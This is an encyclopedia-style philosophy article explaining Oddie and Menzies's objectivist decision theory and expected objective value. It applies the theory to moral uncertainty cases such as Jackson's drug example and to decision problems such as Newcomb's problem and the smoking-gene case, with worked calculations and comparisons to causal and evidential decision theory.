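# Oddie and Menzies's Objectivist Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem

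## The question the 1992 paper answers

Objectivist decision theory is an account of how a moral agent should choose when she is uncertain what her options will lead to. Graham Oddie and Peter Menzies (1992) developed it in *An Objectivist's Guide to Subjective Value*. They worked within consequentialism, the family of moral theories on which whether an act is right depends only on how its consequences compare with those of the alternatives. They hold that a moral agent should aim at objective value. An option's objective value depends on how good its possible outcomes are and on their objective probabilities, whatever the agent thinks. An agent who does not know those probabilities ranks her options by expected objective value, which is an average of the objective values an option might have, weighted by her confidence in each possibility.

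The paper appeared in the journal *Ethics* in April 1992 and again a year later in Philip Pettit's anthology *Consequentialism*. Oddie's *CV* lists the two as equal authors. Oddie was then professor of philosophy at Massey University in New Zealand, and his first book was about truthlikeness, the question of how one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Menzies worked at the Australian National University, where Oddie was a visiting fellow in the last months of 1990. In the obituary *Peter Charles Menzies (1953–2015)*, Price writes that causation was the central focus of Menzies's work for much of his career, and that his doctoral years at Stanford, spent on Newcomb's problem and causal decision theory, set the course for much of it.

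Oddie and Menzies start from the claim that the "primary notion for moral theory" is what is best, or has the greatest objective value, "regardless of how things seem to the agent" (p. 512). They add that "the correct regulative ideal for the moral agent is that of maximising objective value" (p. 513). A regulative ideal is a goal that guides conduct even where nobody can be sure of reaching it. In *Objective consequentialism and the plurality of chances*, Wroński uses the two statements to define objective consequentialism, then raises a difficulty about outcomes that have more than one objective chance.

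The statements leave open what an agent should do when she cannot tell which option is objectively best. She can pursue the best only by relying on her beliefs about the world, which may be incomplete or wrong.

### Chance and credence

Any answer has to distinguish two kinds of probability, chance and credence (degree of belief). Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of bent coin. One kind has a 0.8 chance of landing heads, the other a 0.2 chance. Anna draws a coin and cannot tell which kind it is. Her credence in heads should be 0.5, the average of the two chances, because she thinks the two kinds equally likely. Yet no coin in the bag has a 0.5 chance of landing heads. The chances are properties of the coins and would be the same if nobody had ever examined them, whereas Anna's credence depends on her information.

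Chances also depend on the time. Once the coin has landed heads, the chance of heads is 1, although someone who has not looked may reasonably keep a lower credence.

The American philosopher David Lewis stated the link between the two in his 1980 essay "A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance". His Principal Principle ties credence to known chance: if a reasonable person knows that the chance of some proposition is now *x*, and has no evidence that bypasses the chance, her credence in the proposition should be *x*. In symbols, where *C* is a reasonable initial credence function, *A* a proposition, ch*ₜ* the chance at time *t*, and *E* any admissible evidence:

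*C*(*A* | ch*ₜ*(*A*) = *x* and *E*) = *x*

If Anna learns that she holds a coin of the first kind, her credence in heads should rise to 0.8. The word "admissible" covers an exception. A trustworthy report from the future that the coin lands tails would entitle her to ignore the 0.8, because it bears on the result directly and not through the chance. Lewis thought the principle captured what we know about chance, so he started from belief to explain an objective quantity. The title of the 1992 paper inverts his, and the order of explanation seems to be reversed too. Oddie and Menzies start with objective value and work towards the value an option has from the agent's point of view.

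### Three standards of rightness

Anna's coin also illustrates the dispute about right action. A donor offers a charity $1,000 if Anna calls the toss correctly, nothing if she calls it wrongly, and $600 if she declines to call. The coin favours heads, though Anna does not know this, and this time it will land tails. If actual results determine what is right, Anna should call tails. If objective chances determine it, she should call heads. If her own probabilities determine it, she should decline, since a sure $600 is worth more to the charity than an even gamble on $1,000 (assuming that every dollar does the same good). The three standards give different answers even though they rest on the same view of what is valuable.

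A medical case has dominated the debate. Frank Jackson published the best-known version in *Ethics* in 1991, a year before Oddie and Menzies's paper, and Donald Regan had discussed a similar one in 1980. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If B is the cure, then by the standard of actual results, prescribing B is right and prescribing A is wrong. Jackson holds that Jill ought to prescribe A, the one drug she knows is not the best available. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, finds that almost all commentators agree with Jackson about what Jill should do.

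Switching from results to chances does not by itself help Jill. Mason imagines her discovering afterwards that blood type determines which drug is the cure. In that case, John's blood type was fixed before Jill wrote the prescription, so the chance that B would cure him was already 1 or close to it, and B is best by the standard of chances too. Jill does not know which chances obtain, just as Anna does not know which coin she holds. An objectivist who relies on chances therefore needs something more to guide Jill, and expected objective value fills that role.

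Some philosophers still judge acts by their actual results. Fred Feldman describes a case with Jill's structure and insists that the right act is the one that would in fact be best. Peter Graham argues from the way people give advice. Someone has promised to turn on a light at 6 p.m., and all his evidence indicates that it is not yet 6. A friend who knows the time tells him that he is morally obliged to turn on the light. Graham thinks the friend is right, which would mean that the man had the obligation before he had evidence of it. Mason replies that this assumes the point at issue. She reads the friend's remark as shorthand for a report about the friend's own evidence, and she thinks a sensible listener would ask what that evidence is.

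On the other side, Zimmerman (2006), in *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?*, defends the view that obligation concerns expected value rather than actual value or what the agent perceives as having most actual value. In his 2008 book *Living with Uncertainty*, he rests much of the argument on the example of Jill. He argues that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be morally wrong. Since a conscientious Jill would prescribe the safe drug while knowing that it is not the best, he concludes that prescribing it cannot be wrong.

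In *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, Smith (2011) attacks the premise about conscience. Zimmerman allows that a conscientious person may sometimes risk doing wrong. Suppose Jill's evidence makes it 0.9998 probable that only the actually best act is right. She should still prescribe the safe drug, even though she then runs a 0.9998 risk of acting wrongly. The same holds at 0.99998 and at every higher probability short of certainty. Smith can find no reason why an act might be obligatory at all of these probabilities but not at certainty. Her objection removes one argument for looking to expected value. It does little to weaken the judgement that Jill should prescribe the safe drug, which most people reach without any premise about what conscientious agents never do.

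Mason relies on a distinction between goodness, which belongs to states of affairs however they come about, and rightness, which belongs to an agent's options. In Jill's case, the serious risk of killing John counts against choosing B or C, whichever of them turns out to be the cure. Mason concludes that morality requires us, where possible, to take uncertainty into account when ranking options. This leaves open whose probabilities should measure the risk, a question to which Oddie and Menzies give their own answer.

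### What Oddie and Menzies mean by "objectivism"

Writers in this debate use the same labels for different standards. Mason calls a view objectivist if it holds that an act's actual results determine whether it is right. She uses "prospectivism", a term she takes from Zimmerman, for the view that the right act is the one with the best prospects under uncertainty, and "subjectivism" for the view that rightness depends on what the agent herself believes to be morally appropriate. Oddie and Menzies, she reports, instead distinguish a "subjectivism" that uses subjective probabilities from an "objectivism" that uses objective ones (pages 514–515). Both are forms of prospectivism in Mason's terms.

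| What fixes the right act | Mason's term | Oddie and Menzies's term, as Mason reports it |
|---|---|---|
| The results the act would actually have | Objectivism | – |
| Value weighted by objective probabilities | A form of prospectivism | Objectivism |
| Value weighted by subjective probabilities | A form of prospectivism | Subjectivism |
| What the agent believes is morally appropriate | Subjectivism | – |

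Mason and Smith both list Oddie and Menzies among the defenders of the prospective view, although the paper opens by defining the best without regard to how things seem to the agent. The two descriptions are compatible. Objective value takes account of risk because it weighs outcomes by their chances, so it differs from the value of whatever would in fact happen. It is still independent of the agent because those chances are independent of the agent.

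But the classification can mislead when the chances are all 0 or 1, as they may be for Jill's drugs. A ranking by objective chances then matches a ranking by actual results, and the prospective element disappears. In such cases, Oddie and Menzies differ from Feldman in the advice they can give to an agent who does not know the chances.

Mason cites page 517, where Oddie and Menzies acknowledge that the motive for a prospective theory is to guide action. She doubts that this motive gives such a theory much support. A standard based on what a reasonable agent would believe doesn't help someone who cannot work out what that is, and it may fail to guide her just as the standard of actual results fails to guide Jill. Mason's doubt applies fully to Oddie and Menzies's standard of objective value, which may depend on facts that nobody has discovered. It applies less to expected objective value,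 because that draws on the agent's own credences, though she must still be able to list the possible chances and weigh them.

A further limit, according to Mason, is that Oddie and Menzies deal only with uncertainty about probability, whereas her own account also covers uncertainty about other facts and about values. This excludes less uncertainty about facts than it seems to, since Jill's ignorance of John's blood type, for example, can be redescribed as ignorance of the chances that each drug will cure him. Uncertainty about value is harder to redescribe this way. Mason's example is a person who does not know whether keeping a promise matters more than producing good consequences, and who could know every chance and still not know which matters more.

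### Newcomb's problem

Jill's prescription affects what happens to John. In other decisions, an option is also a sign of something the agent cannot affect, and decision theorists disagree about whether she should take that into account. Their standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced into philosophy in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or take both. Yesterday a highly reliable predictor forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that she would take both. She knows all this, and nothing she does now can change what the boxes contain. Spencer, in a review of a 2018 collection on the subject, calls this version fantastical but says realistic versions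 might arise in monetary policy, first-past-the-post elections and prisoner's dilemmas.

Evidential decision theory ranks options by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that the agent has chosen them. Given that she has taken only the opaque box, it very likely contains the million, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box. Causal decision theory ranks options by what they are expected to cause. Taking only the opaque box does not cause money to be in it, and whatever the predictor did yesterday, the agent ends up $1,000 richer with both boxes than with one. A causal decision theorist therefore takes both.

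In his 1984 Stanford dissertation, *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory*, Menzies used the principle of dominance, which favours an option that does better whatever the state of the world, to argue that Newcomb's problem is a counterexample to Richard Jeffrey's evidential theory. Several philosophers had tried to save Jeffrey's theory by showing that, properly applied, it agrees with the causal theories in such cases. Menzies examined two of these defences in detail and then offered a general argument against any defence of this kind.

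Causal decision theory and the 1992 proposal have a similar structure. Price and Liu observe that causal decision theory, as standardly understood, uses an agent's subjective beliefs about objective relations of causal dependence. Oddie and Menzies likewise combine an agent's credences with objective chances, and on its natural reading their rule also favours taking both boxes.

Evidential decision theorists may find the idea of objective value itself hard to accept. Arif Ahmed and Jack Spencer argue in *Objective Value is Always Newcombizable* that evidential decision theory is incompatible with options having objective values. They disagree about what to conclude from this, and one of them is inclined to give up objective values.

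## Calculating objective value and expected objective value

Two formulas express Oddie and Menzies's rule for an uncertain agent. The formulas and the numbers below are reconstructions, and the notation may differ from that of the 1992 paper.

### The procedure

The agent first lists her options and the possible outcomes of each. She gives every outcome *O* a number, V(*O*), for how good it is. She can choose any zero point and unit, because neither affects how the options rank. But the numbers have to reflect how much better one outcome is than another, because she will weigh possible gains against possible losses.

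Next she lists the chance hypotheses. Each is a full statement of what the chances of each outcome would be, given each option. If hypothesis *h* is true, the objective value of an option *A* is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their chances:

OV*ₕ*(*A*) = Σ Ch*ₕ*(*O* | *A*) × V(*O*)

The sum runs over the outcomes. An option's real objective value is the one it has under the true hypothesis, whatever the agent believes. Since she does not know which hypothesis is true, she multiplies the option's objective value under each hypothesis by her credence in that hypothesis, Cr(*h*), and adds up the products:

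EOV(*A*) = Σ Cr(*h*) × OV*ₕ*(*A*)

She then picks the option with the highest expected objective value.

Anna's bent coin from the charity example shows both steps. If the coin favours heads, calling heads has an objective value of 0.8 × $1,000, or $800, and calling tails has an objective value of $200. If it favours tails, these values are reversed. Anna thinks the two kinds of coin are equally likely, so each call has an expected objective value of $500, and she should take the sure $600 instead.

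Anna could have reached the same answer in one step by multiplying $1,000 by her 0.5 credence in heads, but the longer calculation also shows what she could gain from inquiry. If she could find out which kind of coin she holds, she could make a call with an objective value of $800. Finding out would therefore be worth up to $200 to the charity.

The weights in the second formula are the agent's credences before she acts. Using credences conditional on the act would sometimes lead to a different choice, as in Newcomb's problem. Wolfgang Schwarz, following Lewis, points out that evidential and causal calculations plausibly agree once we hold fixed what the options would bring about.

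The word "would" in the definition of a chance hypothesis also matters. Consequentialists often say that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Hajek objects in *Consequentialism Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals* that this makes no literal sense. If you help an old lady across the street when you could have gone to the pub, your going to the pub has no consequences, because you didn't go. Objective value avoids this form of the problem by using the chances an outcome would have had if you had gone, which assumes that there are facts about those chances.

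Richard Bradley's *Chance as a Guide to Life* defends a basic principle that supports using chances as the weights. If two acts can each lead only to a good outcome or a bad one, and you know the chances, you should choose the act that gives the good outcome the higher chance. Ranking acts by objective value always agrees with this principle. Bradley extends it to cases with more outcomes. Suppose an urn holds 1 red ball, 10 black balls and 89 white ones. One lottery ticket pays $1,000 for red and $10 for black, and another pays $1,000 for red and $10 for white. The second ticket is better because it is at least as likely to pay any given amount or more, and you can see this without putting numbers on how good the prizes are. If value is measured in money, the second ticket's objective value is $18.90 and the first's is $11. In Jill's choice of drugs, no option is superior in this way, so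 the agent must weigh a small gain against a large loss.

### Jackson's drug case

To apply the formulas to Jill's choice, suppose that drug A is certain to relieve John's skin complaint, and that relief is worth 90, a complete cure 100, and death −1,000. Jill has credence 0.5 in each of two chance hypotheses. On one, B is certain to cure John and C is certain to kill him, and on the other their effects are reversed.

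| Option | Objective value if B is the cure | Objective value if C is the cure | Expected objective value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Drug B | 100 | −1,000 | −450 |
| Drug C | −1,000 | 100 | −450 |

The curing drug has the greatest objective value, 100. But Jill does not know which drug that is, and the rule for uncertain agents favours A by a wide margin. It would favour B only if her credence that B is the cure rose above about 0.991. The advice doesn't depend on these particular numbers, but it does depend on relief being nearly as good as a cure. Smith reports that Zimmerman sets a cure at 50, partial relief at 40 and death at −100, which gives the safe drug 40 and each gamble −25. With the original values for cure and death, if relief were worth −500, the outcomes would rank in the same order, but gambling on B or C would be the better choice.

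Jill's case poses an obvious difficulty for objectivism. Oddie and Menzies make maximising objective value the ideal, but under their rule for uncertain agents, Jill should choose a drug she knows falls short of it. If she only wanted the best chance of attaining the ideal, she would prescribe B or C, since each has an even chance of being the best option and A has none.

They answer, in a line Mason quotes from page 530, that "a miss is not always as bad as a mile". An agent can miss the ideal by a little or by a lot, and an option with more objective value comes closer to it. In the numbers above, A is certain to miss the maximum by 10. B attains the maximum if it is the cure and misses it by 1,100 if it is the poison, an average shortfall of 550. The option with the smallest average shortfall is always the one with the highest expected objective value, because the best value attainable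 under each hypothesis does not depend on which option she is assessing. The ideal itself therefore gives an agent who cares how far she falls short a reason to prescribe A.

Mason reaches a similar conclusion with a comparison to tennis. A player has three strategies. One will win many points but lose the match. Of the other two, one will win decisively and the other will lose badly, but she can't tell which is which. Since only winning counts, she should gamble on one of those two. Mason calls the moral equivalent "bestness fetishism", the view that nothing short of the best outcome has any worth. Consequentialists have no reason to accept this view, because they care about goodness, and a partly cured patient is far better off than a dead one.

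Elsewhere in the paper, Mason denies that doing what is prospectively best gets an agent as close as possible to what is best. The two remarks seem to conflict, and the difference between actual and average distance explains why. The curing drug would in fact bring Jill closer to the ideal than A does, and A comes closest only when she averages over what she does not know.

The appeal to near misses also leaves open how an agent should combine small and large shortfalls. Suppose Jill's credence that B is the cure rises to 0.995. B's expected objective value is then 94.5, so the rule of maximising expected objective value favours B. A more cautious agent might still prescribe A, because it limits the worst possible shortfall. Both agents treat a near miss as better than a distant one. Mason allows that a cautious rule of this general kind may sometimes be morally more appropriate, for example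 when the risks fall mainly on one person or group. Oddie and Menzies's remark explains why Jill need not gamble on attaining the ideal, but averaging in particular needs a further argument.

### Whether the rule guides action

Jackson held that a guide to action must in some sense be present to the agent's mind, and that an ethical theory needs "a story from the inside of an agent". Expected objective value can be such a guide for Jill, because she knows the values and her own credences.

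Mason doubts appeals to action guidance partly because "guidance" is ambiguous. It may mean an instruction that a fairly sensible person could follow, or one that a particular agent can follow with whatever abilities she has. A calculation with chance hypotheses may guide the sensible person but be useless to an agent who is confused or in a hurry. Defenders can then call the theory action-guiding only by choosing the more lenient meaning. Mason also notes that calculating expected value can defeat its own purpose if it takes too long or is the wrong sort of thought to have, and that a rule of thumb may then work better.

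Uncertainty about values, which Oddie and Menzies's calculation leaves out, causes a different kind of failure. A review of Zimmerman's 2014 book *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* gives an example. Jill has a safe drug that would ease her patient's condition and two others that would each cure it. She must kill a dog to prepare one cure and destroy the last members of an unremarkable species of lichen to prepare the other. A guru tells her that one of these acts would sacrifice something of immense importance and the other would not, but refuses to say more.

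Jill now knows all the relevant chances, so there is only one chance hypothesis and each option's expected objective value equals its objective value. If V(*O*) stands for the true value of an outcome, the harmless cure ranks highest, but she cannot tell which cure is harmless. This is the same problem as in the original drug case, except that Jill is uncertain about values rather than chances.

Zimmerman's remedy is to replace the true value of each outcome with an average of the values it might have, weighted by each value's probability on the agent's evidence. Oddie and Menzies could do the same. This would make the safe drug best for Jill, but they would have to measure the importance of dogs and lichens on a common scale across rival moral views. The agent could also apply the rule without knowing what is valuable, which would move the theory further from its objectivist starting point.

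### Smith's case of the uninformed doctor

Smith raises a more general challenge to Zimmerman, which is relevant to Oddie and Menzies because their rule has a similar form. Harry, a physician, is treating Renee for a moderately serious tremor. He can do nothing, prescribe treatment F, or prescribe treatment G. Whatever he does, the tremor may disappear (worth 10) or continue (−10). Renee may also lose the use of her right foot (−20) if he does nothing, her left hand (−100) if he prescribes F, or her right hand (−150) if he prescribes G. Harry cannot estimate the probabilities. A reliable senior colleague tells him only that doing nothing would not maximise expected value.

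To make this believable, Smith supposes that the colleague has figures but does not share them. Without treatment, Renee has a 0.9 probability of losing the use of her foot and a 0.2 probability of being cured, for an expected value of −24. With F, she has a 0.9 probability of being cured and a 0.01 probability of losing the use of her hand, for an expected value of 7. Harry does not know these figures or whether F or G is better.

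Smith thinks a conscientious doctor in Harry's position would do nothing. The worst outcome of doing nothing is worth −30, compared with −110 for F and −160 for G. But Harry knows that doing nothing is wrong by the standard of expected value, just as Jill knows that the safe drug is wrong by the standard of actual results. If Jill's case refutes the standard of actual results, Harry's case should refute the standard of expected value. Smith concludes that this style of argument cannot establish any single account of obligation. That includes the rule that doctors should always minimise the worst possible loss, since a case in which the agent has even less information could count against that rule too.

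One reply is that the agent's actual beliefs settle what is prospectively best. Mason argues that the colleague's remark then describes what is best given the colleague's beliefs, and doing nothing can still be best for Harry. In Oddie and Menzies's terms, Harry would treat the remark as evidence about the chances and recalculate with his own credences. If he has no credences about the chances, the formula doesn't rank his options, so the theory has a gap but doesn't give him bad advice. The problem with this reply is that an agent's actual beliefs may be crazy, and Mason wants the standard to use reasonable ones.

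Mason concedes that Smith is right if the standard is reasonable beliefs, and offers a clearer version of the case. Jill has three treatments available. The first will probably cause her patient to lose a foot, and of the other two, one will cure the patient and the other will kill. She knows that a more reasonable person with her evidence could work out which is the cure. So she knows that the first treatment is not prospectively best, but she should not gamble on the others.

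Zimmerman originally answered that an agent ought to do what is prospectively best even when she cannot discover what it is. Mason accepts that a prospectivist can say this, but points out that an objectivist can say the same about what is actually best. Smith objects that expected value appealed only because it was useful to people who could not apply the objective standard, and that nobody would need it if everyone knew everything.

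In *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, Zimmerman changed his view so that evidence counts only if the agent has made use of it. Harry has not worked out the probabilities, so they do not affect his obligation. The book's reviewer finds this hard to accept in other cases. Suppose you ask a better-informed adviser which of two acts you should perform. Your justified credences will shift in favour of whichever act the adviser names, so the advice will become true even if the adviser was deliberately misleading you. Reflection also changes your obligation on Zimmerman's revised view, whereas we normally think it helps us discover what we were already obliged to do.

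Smith's own solution is to keep an objective "ought" and add several subjective ones, each suited to agents with a different amount of information. This seems to be the reply that would require the smallest change to Oddie and Menzies's view. They already distinguish the ideal from the rule for an agent who does not know the chances, and they could add a simpler rule for an agent like Harry who cannot form credences about the chances. They would have to give up any claim that expected objective value is the right guide for every uncertain agent, but they could keep the ideal.

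### Objectivist or prospectivist?

Mason calls the theory prospectivist because it does not judge acts by their actual results. Wroński treats it as objective because its probabilities are chances, which do not depend on anyone's opinion or evidence.

Spelman's *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief* (2017) draws the boundary in much the same place as Wroński. It defines objectivism as the view that an agent's obligations do not depend on her beliefs or evidence. If objective value determines what Jill is obliged to do, the theory is objectivist by this definition, and she violates an obligation by prescribing A. If expected objective value determines it, her obligation depends on her credences, and she meets it by prescribing A.

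Spelman, who defends the view that obligation depends on the agent's beliefs, also separates obligation from what is morally best. A doctor may be obliged to prescribe the drug she believes is best, even though it will kill her patient and doing nothing would be morally better. Oddie and Menzies's theory can similarly use objective value to determine which option is best and expected objective value to determine which one an uncertain agent ought to choose. On that reading, they are objectivists about what is best and prospectivists about what Jill should do.

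## Applying the rule to Newcomb's problem and common-cause cases

In Newcomb's problem, the agent is uncertain only about whether the predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box, so she needs two chance hypotheses, one on which the box is full and one on which it is empty. If each dollar is worth one unit of value, then on either hypothesis taking both boxes has 1,000 more units of objective value than taking only the opaque box.

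The table shows each option's objective value under each hypothesis, and its expected objective value for an agent who thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty. The last column shows each option's expected value under evidential decision theory if the predictor is 99% reliable.

| Option | Objective value if the box is full | Objective value if it is empty | Expected objective value | Evidential expected value |
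|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 501,000 | 11,000 |
| Opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 | 500,000 | 990,000 |

Evidential theory uses the probability that the opaque box is full given each choice. Given that the agent takes both boxes, the probability is 0.01, so the expected value is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. Given that she takes only the opaque box, the probability is 0.99, so the expected value is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Evidential theory would favour taking only the opaque box even if the predictor were right only 51% of the time.

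The agent's credence that the box is full affects both expected objective values equally. If she becomes sure she will take both boxes, she should lower that credence to 0.01, and the values fall to 11,000 for taking both boxes and 10,000 for taking one. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, derive the same constant difference of 1,000 for causal decision theory.

These results come from the reconstructed rule, and Oddie and Menzies may have set up such cases differently. Menzies argued against evidential theory in his dissertation, so he probably would not have wanted a rule that favours one box. But the result depends on two choices in the reconstruction, and changing either would reverse it.

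### Which chances to use

One choice in applying the rule is which time's chances to use. Suppose that yesterday, before the prediction, there was a 0.99 chance that the predictor would be right, whichever option the agent went on to choose. The chance that the opaque box would be full was then 0.99 given that she would take only that box, and 0.01 given that she would take both. If we put yesterday's chances into the formula for objective value, one-boxing gets 990,000 and two-boxing gets 11,000. These match the evidential figures, although the calculation uses no credences.

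By the time the agent chooses, the prediction has been made, so the chance that the box is full is either 1 or 0 and is the same whichever option she takes. The rule uses the chances at the time of choice because earlier chances include possibilities she can no longer bring about. Similarly, before Jill's patient John was conceived, there may have been a 0.5 chance that he would have the blood type that makes drug B a cure, but that chance does not measure what B would do for him now.

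Vinci (1988), in *Objective chance, indicative conditionals and decision theory*, proposed a theory that uses objective chances and agrees with causal decision theory in the standard common-cause examples, but favours one box in Newcomb's problem. He thought that dominance reasoning and the dispute about back-tracking counterfactuals had distracted decision theorists. A back-tracking counterfactual is a claim that the past would have been different if the agent were to act differently now, such as "if I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it". The reconstructed rule excludes this reasoning because a chance hypothesis specifies what each option would lead to with the past held fixed.

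### Which credences to use

The other choice is how to weight the hypotheses. Suppose the agent uses chances from the time of choice but weights each hypothesis by her credence in it given the option she is assessing. She then gives a full box a weight of 0.99 when assessing one-boxing, which scores 990,000, and a weight of 0.01 when assessing two-boxing, which scores 11,000. These are the same scores that evidential decision theory gives.

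This will happen in every case where she follows Lewis's Principal Principle and has no inadmissible evidence. Her credence in an outcome *O* given an option *A* is then:

Cr(*O* | *A*) = Σ Cr(*h* | *A*) × Ch*ₕ*(*O* | *A*)

The sum runs over the chance hypotheses. Multiplying each outcome's value by this credence and adding the products gives the option's evidential expected value. The reconstructed rule differs only in using Cr(*h*) in place of Cr(*h* | *A*).

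A belief in objective value does not settle which weights are correct. Spencer and Wells point out that both theories can treat expected value as an estimate of an option's actual value. The causal theorist makes the estimate with her present credences, and the evidential theorist makes it on the supposition that she chooses the option. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Schwarz's textbook, traces the disagreement to the states of the world that an agent lists when she sets up a decision. Both theories require these states to be independent of her acts, but evidential theory requires that her acts give her no evidence about the states, while causal theory requires that her acts have no influence on them. The contents of the opaque box meet only the causal requirement, because the agent's choice is evidence about what is in the box but does not affect it.

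Oddie and Menzies's remark about near misses suggests a reason for an objectivist to use her present credences. On either hypothesis, one-boxing falls short of the best available option by 1,000 and two-boxing does not fall short, so the average shortfalls are 1,000 and 0 whether or not the weights are conditional on the act. An agent who wants to come as close as possible to maximising objective value should therefore take both boxes, even if she uses conditional weights, as an evidential theorist does. The evidential theorist can reply that she cares about how much good there will be, and that coming close to the best available option matters little if all the available options are poor. The dispute is then about what a moral agent should aim at. Since Oddie and Menzies say that she should aim at maximising objective value, they have a reason to reject conditional weights that a neutral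 decision theorist may lack.

### A gene that causes both smoking and disease

Newcomb's problem requires an extraordinary predictor, but an act can also be evidence for an outcome it does not influence in more ordinary cases, where the two share a common cause. Suppose a gene makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to develop a disease, but smoking itself has no effect on the disease. Smoking gives the agent pleasure worth 10, and the disease has a value of −100 for her. Her chance of disease is 0.8 if she has the gene and 0.1 if she does not.

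If she has the gene, smoking has an objective value of 10 − 80 = −70, and abstaining has an objective value of −80. If she lacks the gene, the values are 0 and −10. Her credence that she has the gene is 0.3, so the expected objective value is −21 for smoking and −31 for abstaining, and she should smoke.

Evidential theory may lead to the opposite choice. Suppose her credence that she has the gene would be 0.6 given that she smokes and 0.1 given that she abstains. These figures fit her overall credence of 0.3 if she thinks there is a 0.4 probability that she will smoke. Smoking then scores 0.6 × −70 + 0.4 × 0 = −42, while abstaining scores 0.1 × −80 + 0.9 × −10 = −17. Abstaining scores higher because it would be evidence that she lacks the gene, even though it would not change her genes.

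Under the rule, abstaining would be the right choice for her if smoking itself were harmful enough. If smoking raised her chance of disease by 0.15 whether or not she had the gene, its expected objective value would fall by 15, to −36, which is below the −31 for abstaining. With these values for pleasure and disease, any increase of more than 0.1 would make abstaining the better choice.

Some evidential theorists deny that their theory recommends abstaining in the original case. If the gene makes people smoke by giving them a craving, she can notice the craving before she decides. Once she has taken it into account, her decision may give her no further evidence about her genes. Her credence that she has the gene is then the same whether she smokes or abstains, and smoking has the higher expected value by 10. Spencer and Wells mention that Ellery Eells argued in 1982 that evidential theory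 also recommends two boxes in Newcomb's problem, but most writers on both sides think it recommends one. The reconstructed rule does not depend on whether she can detect a craving, because it ignores the evidence her act would provide.

### Comparison with other causal theories

Causal decision theorists have expressed their view in several ways. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper weighted outcomes by the agent's credences in counterfactuals such as "if I were to take both boxes, I would get $1,001,000". In 1981, Lewis used credences in dependency hypotheses, which are claims about whether and how the things an agent cares about depend on what she does. In 1984, Brian Skyrms used expected chance, the agent's estimate of the chance that an option would lead to an outcome. Spencer and Wells say that any of these versions would work equally well in their argument about Newcomb's problem.

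The reconstructed rule is closest to Skyrms's version. It averages over outcomes first and hypotheses second, but reversing the order gives the same total:

EOV(*A*) = Σ V(*O*) × [Σ Cr(*h*) × Ch*ₕ*(*O* | *A*)]

The outer sum runs over outcomes and the inner sum over hypotheses. The part in square brackets is the expected chance of *O* if the agent chooses *A*. A chance hypothesis can also serve as one of Lewis's dependency hypotheses if it includes everything relevant that the agent's options might affect.

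In its simplest form, the counterfactual version assumes more than the chance version, because it requires a fact about exactly which outcome each option would produce. If nobody tosses Anna's bent coin, it requires a fact about whether the coin would have landed heads, while the chance version requires only that heads would have had a chance of 0.8 or 0.2. This difference doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem, because the contents of the boxes settle what each option would pay.

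The objectivist version mainly adds a reason for using the formula. In standard causal decision theory, V(*O*) represents how much the agent wants an outcome, so a selfish agent and a generous one with the same credences may get different advice. Oddie and Menzies instead use the outcome's objective value, so both agents should choose the same act. Expected objective value is each agent's estimate of something they ought to pursue whatever they want.

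This explanation is only as secure as the objective facts it relies on. In *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu challenge the assumption that causal relations can be understood independently of their role in decision theory. Lewis recognised that decision theory gives us reason to understand chance partly in terms of the choices it guides. They think he failed to see that the same is true of causation, and that his unwavering support for two-boxing reflects this. If they are right, an objectivist cannot first discover what an agent's options would cause and then use that to settle how she should choose, because working out what the options would cause already depends partly on how she should choose.

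### Arguments from objective value to two-boxing

Two-boxers usually appeal to dominance, but the principle needs a restriction. Spencer and Wells describe an extortionist who will smash a woman's windscreen unless she pays $10. She should pay, because her payment determines whether she needs a new $1,000 windscreen. Unrestricted dominance would favor not paying, since that leaves her $10 better off whether the windscreen ends up broken or intact. Two-boxers therefore apply dominance only to states that the agent knows she cannot influence, such as the contents of the opaque box.

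Spencer and Wells think that even the restricted principle is false. They imagine a firefighter who has lost her notes about which of three doors to use. She remembers that the middle door is nearly the best, and that one of the other two is slightly better and the other is useless. The right-hand door would be better than both others in every relevant state, but she doesn't know this and has no time to work it out, so she should use the middle door. They reach the same conclusion about agents who reason perfectly, using a case in which a predictor tries to frustrate the agent.

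Oddie and Menzies replace dominance with a principle about knowledge. If an agent knows that one option has the most actual value, and would still know this on the supposition that she chooses it, then she ought to choose it. The agent in Newcomb's problem knows that two-boxing will bring her more than one-boxing would, even though she doesn't know whether it will bring her $1,000 or $1,001,000. Supposing that she takes both boxes does not undermine that knowledge.

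Another of Spencer and Wells's examples shows why the knowledge must survive the supposition. Four boxes are in a row. The two in the middle are transparent and contain $9 each. The two at the ends are opaque, and one contains $10 while the other is empty. A reliable predictor has put the $10 at the right end if it expected the agent to choose either box on the left, and at the left end if it expected her to choose either box on the right. She believes she will choose the middle-left box, so she can know that the $10 is at the right end. But if she supposes that she will choose the box at that end, she should expect it to be empty. They conclude that she should take one of the $9 boxes.

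Spencer and Wells's argument concerns actual value, so it supports Oddie and Menzies directly only when the relevant chances are 0 or 1. They consider a broader definition that weights outcomes by their chances, as objective value does, but doubt that it could play the same part in their theory. This doubt matters little in the standard Newcomb problem, where actual and objective value coincide. It matters more if Anna knows that her coin favours heads but has a trustworthy report from the future that it will land tails. She knows that calling heads has more objective value, but she should call tails. An objectivist version of the principle would have to exclude evidence of this kind.

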